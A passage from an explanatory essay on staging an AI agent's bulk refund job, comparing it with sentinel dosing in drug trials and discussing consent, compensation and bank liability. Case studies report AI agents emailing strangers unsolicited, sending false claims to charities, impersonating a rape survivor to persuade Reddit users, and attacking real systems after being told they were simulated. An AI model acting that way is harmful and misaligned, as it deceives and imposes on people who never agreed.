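1. One volunteer in the group receives a single dose. If the trial uses a placebo, a second volunteer may receive that at the same time.
2. The researchers wait for an interval that depends on how the drug behaves and how much they don't know about it.
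3. They review all the data from the sentinel before they treat the rest of the group.
4. They stop if the data meet any of the stopping rules they wrote down beforehand.

*TRUE-1* is a protocol for testing a snakebite drug in healthy Kenyan adults. In one group of eight, it doses one person, the sentinel, at least 24 hours before the other seven. In the next group, the wait is at least 72 hours.

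#### What one person can't show

A sentinel reliably reveals only faults that affect nearly everyone. Bonate and colleagues point out that if a drug seriously harms one person in ten, a single sentinel has a 10% chance of showing it, and a group of six has about an even chance. They therefore warn of a "false sense of security" when the sentinel stays well. The retailer's 2% fault would appear in a batch of one 2% of the time and in a batch of six 11% of the time.

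In 2016, a volunteer died in a French trial of another drug, BIA 10-2474. The harm appeared on the fifth and sixth days of repeated doses and did not affect everyone, so it is unclear whether a sentinel would have helped. Some of the retailer's faults are also slow to appear. Closed accounts, for example, may take two days to show up.

Bonate and colleagues want researchers to use sentinels only where the risk justifies the delay. They overstate the European rule by describing it as a strict mandate, since the guideline lets researchers skip the sentinel if they give a clear scientific reason. Their argument is also weaker for a bulk mailing, because one refund takes minutes to send and can show that every email has a broken link or that the bank rejects the whole file. The retailer should send one refund first and then the batch of several hundred, because the two steps find different faults.

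Hinder and Sinha (2025), in *Letter to the editor of the Brit J Clin Pharmacol*, praise a proposal to consider sentinels later in a drug's development as well, whenever a trial moves to an untested dose or duration. Similarly, the retailer should go back to a single payment when the job reaches its first customer in a new country or its first refund above $200.

#### When should one complaint stop the job?

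For trials in healthy volunteers, the European Medicines Agency requires researchers to stop giving the drug after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but less serious reactions in two people in the same group. It also tells them to compare the highest individual drug level, not the average, with the safety limit. The retailer could stop the job after one email that shows a customer somebody else's details, or after two wrong sums. It could also check individual refunds, because an average of $25.10 can look fine when one customer has received $65 instead of $25.

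An example from the Royal Statistical Society supports stopping after a single bad case. A researcher is 99% sure that a drug harms one person in 1,000 and leaves a 1% chance that it harms 80%. The first volunteer's risk is about 0.9%. If that volunteer falls ill, the researcher should now think it 89% likely that the drug is the dangerous kind, and the second volunteer's risk rises to 71%. An agent's errors also often share a cause, so if one customer received $3,000 instead of 3,000 yen, others probably did too.

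### Who should go first?

Li and colleagues note that companies usually choose the first users of a new feature at random. The retailer could choose its first batch in at least four other ways, all of which seem kinder or more convenient.

| First recipients | Do they resemble the rest? | Pressure to accept | Severity of a mistake | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who are owed refunds | Poorly, because their records are unusually complete | High, because the employer is asking | Usually low, and easy to put right | Staff bear the risk, but also get their money first |
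| Volunteers | Partly, because keen customers sign up | Low, unless the reward is large | Varies, though they are alert to mistakes | Good, if everyone had the chance to sign up |
| Customers owed small sums | Well, except for faults in large refunds | They have no say unless someone asks them | Usually low | Acceptable if the sum is small for them too |
| Customers who are easiest to compensate | Partly, because their details are up to date | They have no say unless someone asks them | Low, if the retailer acts quickly | Loyal customers bear the risk |
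| Random draw | Best | They have no say unless someone asks them | Can be high for a few | Everyone has the same chance |

Employees are the most tempting choice because they can walk over to the refunds team to report a mistake and are easy to apologise to, but a first batch made up only of employees would miss this fault. They would receive actual refunds, whereas colleagues who read proofs see only the email. But their records are complete, so the missing currency would go unnoticed, as it did in the proofs. If the first 400 refunds went to employees, none would be wrong, the retailer would carry on, and all 800 affected customers would get wrong refunds in the main run.

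An employee may also find it hard to refuse to be in the first batch. She may not want colleagues to see what she bought, or may worry that returning an overpayment late will look like theft. If the refunds are correct, customers could reasonably ask why staff were refunded first. A few employees who volunteer are useful as sentinels, but they can't replace a batch of customers.

Volunteers are freer to refuse, unless the reward is too tempting. The ethics committee for the TGN1412 trial asked how the researchers had set a payment that seemed high. The timing of an invitation also affects who accepts it. The Royal Statistical Society notes that manual workers are more available for trials in winter and school teachers in summer. The retailer's volunteers would be people who read its emails promptly, so they would reveal little about customers who never open its emails. The invitation would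 also be a bulk message that needs testing.

Small refunds are a better compromise. Paying $300 to a customer owed 300 yen (about $2) reveals the same currency fault as paying $3,000 to one owed 3,000 yen, with a tenth of the money at stake. But people may not check a $2 refund, so the retailer is less likely to hear about a mistake. Small refunds also can't reveal faults that affect only larger amounts, such as the bank's software reading "$1,250.00" as $1 because it stops at the comma.

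Choosing customers who are easy to compensate reduces the harm from each mistake. They have current phone numbers and order often, so staff can reach them and correct a shortfall the same day. But their recent records are the least likely to contain old errors, and the retailer would be exposing them to extra risk because they are loyal.

A random draw is the best starting point because it includes faulty records in roughly their true proportion and gives everyone the same chance of being first. The retailer can improve it by drawing separately from each country, bank and email provider so that no large group is missing, and can leave the largest refunds for a later batch.

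### Robust customers and fragile ones

A random draw will sometimes pick people for whom a mistake is much worse. An unexpected $3,000 can put someone over the savings limit for a welfare benefit, and a customer who spends the money may be unable to return it. Leaving such people out of the first batch is humane, but then the retailer can't learn how the job affects them.

Suppose the retailer can identify 2,000 of the 40,000 customers as fragile, and a fault affects half of them and nobody else. A random batch of 400 would include about 20 fragile customers and harm 10. If the retailer then has a 0.9 chance of noticing the fault, the expected total harmed is 109. If it leaves all fragile customers out of the first batch, the fault doesn't show up there and the main run harms 1,000.

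The retailer can combine these plans. It can start with customers who can absorb a mistake, to find the faults that affect everyone, and then send refunds to five fragile customers one at a time, with a member of staff checking each result before the next refund goes out. If a fault affects half of all fragile customers, there is only a 3% chance that all five escape it, and if staff recognise the first case, it harms just one person.

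It isn't always obvious who is robust. Drug researchers often start with healthy people, but the Royal Statistical Society reports that adults aged 18 to 40 are particularly prone to the kind of immune stimulation that TGN1412 caused in the six men, who were 19 to 34. The British expert group suggested that patients with the disease may sometimes be better first subjects for drugs that act on the immune system. However, the European Medicines Agency lists reasons for caution with patients, including other medicines that can interact with the drug or make its effects hard to interpret.

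A regular customer with twelve orders may be robust to some faults, because she trusts the retailer and can wait for a correction, but she is also the customer an agent is most likely to pay twice, because she has several refunds under one name. The retailer should therefore judge robustness separately for each fault it has in mind, and keep some randomness in the draw for faults it hasn't thought of.

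### What volunteers have that customers lack

The comparison with drug trials fails on consent and supervision. Trial volunteers agree to take part, whereas the retailer's customers may not know that there is a first batch. The European Medicines Agency also expects volunteers to be closely supervised during and after dosing, with emergency equipment and trained staff at hand. The retailer learns of a mistake in a refund email only if the customer gets in touch.

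Even close observation doesn't help if the results arrive too late to act on. In the TGN1412 trial, an outside laboratory analysed blood samples taken eight hours after the infusions, so doctors didn't have the results while the men's condition was getting worse. The Royal Statistical Society recommends that every trial plan state when staff will collect samples and how long the results will take. The retailer's pause after the first batch should be long enough for the slowest warning it relies on to arrive, whether that is a returned payment or a letter of complaint.

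The retailer can also look for mistakes instead of waiting for complaints. If eight of the first 400 customers have a wrong refund and staff phone 100 customers at random, they have about a 90% chance of choosing at least one of the eight. At three minutes a call, that takes five hours. Some customers won't answer, and others will suspect fraud, so staff should never ask for bank details and should invite people to call back on the number in the public notice. It also makes sense to send the batch on a weekday morning, when the refunds team and the banks are at work.

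## May people be exposed to possible errors without their consent, and what are they owed?

Whether the retailer may put its first 400 customers at risk without asking them depends largely on what would have happened to them otherwise.

### The case for not asking

Suppose the retailer will send all 40,000 refunds either way. If it sends them all at once, each customer has a 2% chance of a wrong refund. A customer in the first batch of a staged release has the same 2% chance, so going first leaves her no worse off, and the customers after her are much safer. If the first batch is chosen at random and the retailer is certain to notice the fault in it and stop, each customer's risk before the draw falls from 2% to 0.02%. If the retailer has a 1 in 10 chance of missing the fault, the risk is about 0.2%. A customer who thought only of herself should therefore prefer the staged plan.

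Asking for consent also has problems. The request would be one more unexpected message about money, and mostly keen customers would answer it. The retailer also couldn't describe the risk properly, because it would fix any fault it knew about.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, wrote *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) in response to the outrage over a study in which Facebook changed the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts shown to 689,003 users for a week. An A/B test gives one group version A and another version B and compares the results. Meyer's "A/B illusion" is the tendency to find such a test suspicious while accepting that the company could have given everyone A or everyone B untested. She argued that a company that imposes an untested change on everyone also takes a chance with people's interests, and learns less from the result.

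### Do people object to tests or to bad policies?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections. Some participants read that the director would print safety instructions on doctors' badges, some that the director would hang posters of them, and some that the director would randomly assign patients to one or the other and then adopt whichever worked better. Each participant rated how appropriate the plan they read about was on a five-point scale.

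Participants often rated the test as less appropriate than either policy alone. This pattern appeared in areas from health care to self-driving car design, and was about as strong among people with more education and professionals in the relevant field. Some participants seemed to think that applying a policy to half the patients requires consent but applying it to all of them doesn't, though this belief explained only part of the effect.

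Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn argued that people can give such ratings without disliking experiments. Suppose half the participants rate the badges 5 and the posters 2, and the other half do the reverse, so each policy averages 3.5. If everyone rates the experiment by the policy they like less, the experiment averages 2, even though nobody objects to experimenting.

*Critical Condition* (2020) reports six studies in which people rated either a company's policy changes or an experiment that tested those changes. When people found all the changes acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When one change was unacceptable, they disliked the experiment somewhat less than they disliked that change.

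Heck, Meyer and colleagues replied later in 2020 with five studies of 1,955 people, in which each participant rated both policies and the experiment. That design removes the averaging problem, and participants still often disapproved of an experiment despite approving of both policies. So some people seem to dislike experiments as such, though how many probably depends on the scenario.

These results apply only loosely to the retailer. All its customers eventually get the same treatment and only the order differs, so none can complain of having received the worse version. The finding from *Critical Condition* probably matters more in practice, because it suggests that customers will judge the first batch by the worst thing it did to anyone. Surveys can't settle whether the first batch is permissible, since the public can be wrong about that in either direction.

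### What if nobody sent anything?

The argument for staging compares the first batch with a full release, so it works only if the full release would have been acceptable. A company that plans to email a million strangers can't justify the first thousand emails by saying it would otherwise have sent the million, because it could also have sent none.

If the retailer never sent the money, customers would be worse off than if it sent the money with some risk of error. But the retailer could also wait a week and test more. If it skips an easy check of the queue and lets 400 customers find the fault instead, they are entitled to object, even though a full release would have been worse.

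A second objection is that staging protects only the customers in later batches from faults. A customer in the first batch gets her refund a little earlier, but she gets none of that protection. The retailer knows that its tests are incomplete and is using her to find the faults they missed.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that nobody may expose another person to a risk of harm. He allows an exception if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive. Without such exceptions, ordinary life would be impossible, because every driver puts pedestrians at risk. Hansson doesn't accept that a risk is justified merely because total benefits exceed total risks, since that would allow someone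 to load the risks onto one person for the convenience of everyone else.

The retailer's customers can be part of such a system. If the retailer runs 100 bulk jobs and randomly picks 1% of customers to go first each time, each customer will go first about once and be protected by others about 99 times. The exchange is no longer mutual if the retailer always starts with the same loyal customers because they are easy to reach. Strangers who will receive only one message aren't part of the exchange at all, because they won't benefit from safer mailings in future.

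Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, agrees with Meyer that introducing something new into society is an experiment whether or not anyone calls it one, but he draws a stricter conclusion. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists 16 conditions for experimenting responsibly. Several describe staging. Experimenters should first use other reasonable ways of learning, contain the risks, scale up deliberately, monitor what happens, and be able and willing to stop. Others require protections that staging doesn't provide. The people affected should be informed, have some influence and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people need extra protection, and harm should be reversible or else compensated.

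Van de Poel doesn't require each person's consent, because one refusal could then block a technology that affects thousands of people. That makes his list usable for a bulk mailing. The retailer can add a sentence to its public notice saying that refunds go out in stages and giving a phone number for anyone who wants to be paid another way. The notice informs customers without sending them anything, though many will never read it.

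### Thank-you notes on Christmas Day

AI Village's agents had already sent charities false claims about a benefits tool when, on 25 December 2025, the project's organisers gave them the goal of doing random acts of kindness. Willison's *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025) reconstructs what followed from the project's public logs. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers, including Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. It found his email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, which brings up a version of the page that shows the author's email address. It then emailed him six paragraphs of praise.

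The agent took care to confirm the recipient, watch for the "Message sent" notice and check that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59. Pike was furious, and his public reply made it clear that he objected because he found the message insulting, not because of a factual error.

Staging would hardly have helped. The agent emailed Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, Guido van Rossum at 10:28 and Pike at 10:43. By the time it wrote to Pike, it had in effect already sent two batches of one, about 15 minutes apart, and had seen no complaint. Pike would have lost nothing if the agent had sent no emails, so the comparison with a full release doesn't justify the email to him either.

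Willison argued that agents can be expected to make mistakes and that the organisers erred by letting them send unsolicited email to real people without human review. In his view, only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, that they need real accounts to show how well they can do real work, and that the time wasted was probably minimal. He also conceded that the organisers should have told the agents to stop earlier. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* also quotes Binksmith as calling it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

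The benefit Binksmith describes goes to people who study agents, and Pike had not agreed to help them. Binksmith is probably right that an unwanted email takes little time to delete, but this one also carried a notice that conversations with the agent are published by default. Anyone who wrote back to complain could have had their reply added to the project's public record.

### A legal deadline from a stranger

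In late 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University studied how websites handle requests under privacy laws in California and Europe. Posing as ordinary people with invented names, they emailed website owners to ask how the site would process a request for personal data. Some emails cited the California Civil Code and asked for an answer within 45 days.

The researchers saw this as a short questionnaire, but to someone running a hobby site alone it looked like an attempt at fraud or the first step towards a lawsuit. Some recipients sought legal advice. Princeton's ethics board had determined that the project was not research on human subjects because the questions were about websites' procedures, but people still had to read the emails and worry about them.

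Researchers may sometimes experiment on people without their consent. Economists have sent employers thousands of invented job applications to measure racial discrimination. Asking permission would have ruined the result, the public benefit was large, and each employer lost only the few minutes it takes to read a CV. The deception in the Princeton-Radboud study could be defended on similar grounds, but the legal deadline made its emails far more burdensome.

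A small trial would have worked in this case. The researchers could have shown the text to ten owners of small websites who had agreed to take part, and asked what they would do if they received it. At least one would probably have mentioned a lawyer, and the researchers could then have removed the deadline before emailing anyone without warning.

Jonathan Mayer, the senior researcher, handled the aftermath well. He stopped the study, apologised in his own name, accepted responsibility, sent one follow-up message telling recipients they could disregard the earlier email, and promised to delete the responses. But these steps would not cover the legal fees of any recipient who had consulted a lawyer.

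### Invented witnesses on Reddit

Over about four months, researchers connected with the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some comments were written in the voice of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first used the recipient's earlier posts to guess their age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

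The researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted, so this experiment had the human review that Willison found missing at AI Village. The review didn't help the people who had confided in an invented rape survivor. Reviewers who accept the purpose of a job will pass messages that serve it, and the purpose here was to measure how persuasive disguised comments are.

The researchers argued that users had to be unaware of the experiment for it to be realistic, and that the public needs to know how persuasive such systems are. The experiment also arguably added little to a risk users already faced, since other people can post disguised AI comments. This resembles Meyer's argument, but her argument depends on the tested option being one that a company could properly give to everyone, and nobody thinks it acceptable to deceive the whole forum in this way. She and her critics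 should therefore agree that her argument does not justify the Zurich experiment.

The researchers falsely told the models that the users had consented. This removed a reason for the models to refuse, as it did when Anthropic's models attacked real systems after their operator falsely told them they were in a simulation. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish.

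### Customers and strangers

The three cases and the retailer's refunds differ mainly in what the recipient would lose if the message never came. The table applies that test to some common messages.

| Message | If the recipient never got it | What the sender needs before the first batch |
|---|---|---|
| A refund due to a customer | She would be out of pocket | A public notice that refunds go out in stages |
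| A warning that a product may catch fire | She could be hurt | Nothing that would delay the warning |
| An offer to a customer who signed up for offers | She would lose little | An easy way to unsubscribe |
| A factual question to a stranger's business | The owner would save some time | A true sender's name, and a clear statement that no answer is required |
| A friendly note to a stranger | The stranger would lose nothing | A person who has chosen this recipient and read this text |
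| A disguised attempt to change someone's mind | The person would be better off | That person's consent |

A customer who expects a refund has accepted that the retailer may write to her about it, with the usual risk of a mistake, but being a customer doesn't mean she has agreed to an experiment on whether a sadder email makes people less likely to complain. If the retailer runs that experiment, it can no longer argue that she would have received the same message anyway.

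The European Union generally requires prior consent for marketing emails to individuals, except when a company writes to existing customers about similar products. US federal law mostly lets companies send marketing emails without prior consent but requires them to stop when the recipient asks. When an agent emails an international list, a program outside the agent should therefore apply the stricter rule to individuals in the EU.

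### What the first recipients are owed

If the retailer doesn't ask customers before exposing them to a possible error, it should at least make sure the error doesn't cost them money. A small first batch makes a generous promise affordable. If eight customers each receive $3,000 instead of $20, the excess is $23,840, and the retailer could write off all of it. With 800 such customers, the excess would be almost $2.4 million, which few companies would promise to forgive. The retailer should set the money aside before it sends anything.

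#### Notice and correction

The retailer should tell the affected customers as soon as it has confirmed the fault, even if it can't yet fully explain it. Once one customer has reported a missing currency, a program can find the other seven affected customers in seconds. The other 392 received correct emails, so a correction would only confuse them. When an email has shown one customer's bank details to another, the retailer should call the person whose details leaked sooner. European data protection law also gives a company 72 hours to report most such leaks to the regulator.

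A correction should give the customer the right figure and tell her what she has to do, which should usually be nothing. Staff should write and check it themselves, because it is another outward-facing action and the agent that made the original mistake may repeat it.

For a stranger, a correction is another unwanted message, so Mayer's single follow-up is a good model. The sender can apologise, ask for no reply, delete the address and not write again.

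#### Repayment without a damaging clawback

A shortfall is simple to repay: the retailer sends the difference the same day, along with any bank charge that the shortfall caused.

Excess payments are harder. US rules for ACH payments give a sender five banking days after settlement to reverse a payment of the wrong amount, and the sender must reverse the whole sum. Suppose a retailer sends a customer $3,000 instead of $20, and she spends $600 on a car repair, leaving $2,400 in her account. To reverse the payment, the retailer would have to try to take back all $3,000. The reversal might fail, or it might overdraw her account and make her rent payment bounce. She would then be worse off than if the retailer had never tried to pay her, though she did nothing wrong.

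An agent shouldn't be able to start reversals for this reason, even though a reversal looks like the obvious compensating action. A member of staff should first ask the customer what she can return. The retailer can let her keep the $20, take back what she still has, accept instalments for the rest or write it off, and cover any fees. If the money briefly put her over the savings limit for a welfare benefit, she will also need a letter confirming that the payment was the retailer's mistake.

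American courts often take a similar view. Someone who receives money by mistake generally has to return it, but a court may reduce the amount if she spent it in good faith and repaying all of it would leave her worse off. This defence doesn't protect someone who knew about the mistake, and a person who was owed $20 and received $3,000 can't easily claim to have expected that much. The retailer can still choose to be more lenient than a court, particularly when it chose her to go first.

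#### Losses from believing the message

A wrong message can cost a customer money even if the agent makes no payment. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages because the airline's chatbot had wrongly stated that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

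Moffatt relied on a plausible statement. A customer who books a trip because an email says she will get a $3,000 refund has a weaker claim if she knew she was owed 3,000 yen, but one who reads $65 instead of $25 has little reason to doubt it. A single decision by a small tribunal doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it makes it unwise for a company to assume it can blame the agent.

#### A person to talk to

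The customer should get the name and direct phone number of a person who can change the outcome. A general mailbox answered by the same agent isn't enough, because the agent may confidently assure her that the wrong amount is correct. The name also shows who is responsible. The note to Pike was signed with an AI model's name, and Willison saw several people blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project.

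For 400 customers, this takes one or two people a few days. If the retailer can't spare them, it isn't ready to send the first batch.

### Who bears the cost when an agent pays wrongly?

AI systems have no legal personhood in the United States, so they can't be made to pay damages and a court has to hold a user, a developer or some other legal party responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law. In late 2026, American banks are trying to avoid being held responsible.

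People have begun giving personal agents their banking passwords, and banks have responded. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October that major banks had detected such agents in customers' accounts. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which relays a Wired report, JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from using customers' login details, PNC restricted their transfers and payments, Bank of America warned customers not to share passwords with AI systems, and Citi and Wells Fargo changed their terms. PYMNTS reported Wells Fargo's change under the title *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

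#### What the banks' own texts contain

The banks' documents mostly support these reports, but they differ in how firmly they commit the customer.

- Citi (2026) is the most explicit. Under a section added in November, the bank treats everything done by a third-party agent with the customer's login as authorised by the customer. That includes instructions the agent misread and actions beyond its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The bank accepts no duty to investigate whether the agent disobeyed. The section doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi itself provides.
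- Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank's summary of terms in force since 24 November, is milder. Requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The summary does not mention misread instructions, which The Korea Daily includes in its account of the new terms.
- Chase tells customers on its security page that if they share their login details, they "may be responsible" for what follows. This is a warning and not a contract term.

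The idea is older than AI agents. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated as authorised any transactions by a person the customer had let into the account, including those the customer "did not want or intend". The bank had applied the same principle to bookkeepers and relatives.

#### What the law leaves open

A bank's terms can't waive a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which protects consumers' electronic payments in the United States. That is why Citi's terms refer to applicable law. Who bears the loss from an agent's mistaken payment therefore depends largely on whether the Act treats the payment as unauthorised. If it does, the bank bears most of the loss, provided that the consumer reports the payment in time.

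The answer depends on Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, defines an "access device" under the regulation as a card, code or other means of access to an account, which includes a password. If a consumer gives an access device to someone else, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

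The law firm Goodwin considers liability largely settled. Its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) says that someone who hands over login details is responsible for what the recipient, human or AI, does with them, unless the bank had been told that the permission had ended or broke its own security procedures. Dickinson Bradshaw is less sure. Its *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect electronic fund transfer", and warns that banks may end up covering agents' mistakes without meaning to.

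Goodwin has the better argument in most cases. If an agent orders a payment of $3,000 instead of $30 and the bank sends $3,000, the bank has done what it was told, so it is hard to call the transfer incorrect. Some doubt remains because the regulation refers to giving a "person" access, and an agent isn't a person. A bank can answer that the person is the company running the agent. If the agent runs on the customer's own computer, as OpenClaw does, no other person is involved, so the payment is probably the customer's own.

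No court seems to have settled this yet. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. The Consumer Bankers Association, the banks' trade body, says it is uncertain how existing rules apply to payments by agents, but it said in a press release that it isn't calling for immediate regulation. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to go in the opposite direction.

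The user's claim against the company that made the agent is even less settled, and Goodwin sees the real risk there. Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, wants AI developers to bear the cost of such accidents. He has an obvious interest in that answer, but it has some merit, since the developer, unlike the bank, can fix an agent that misreads amounts. Proof will be a problem for everyone. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A user who keeps the original instruction, for instance in a signed mandate, will be much better able to prove what they authorised.

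#### Where this leaves the retailer

Regulation E protects consumers, so it doesn't help a company whose own agent pays the wrong sum from a business account. Under Citi's agreement, the bank's security checks verify who authorised a transfer and are not meant to catch errors in its content. The retailer will therefore initially bear the loss from a $3,000 refund. It may be able to recover some of that from the agent's supplier, depending on their contract, and should check before the job whether the contract caps damages.

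None of these rules reduces what the retailer owes its customers, and the banks' new terms may make customers more dependent on it. Suppose a customer's personal agent reads the email promising $3,000 and pays a $500 deposit on a holiday before the correction arrives. Her bank will probably treat the deposit as her own payment, and the travel company may refuse to return it. The retailer that sent the wrong figure may then be the only one she can ask for the money.
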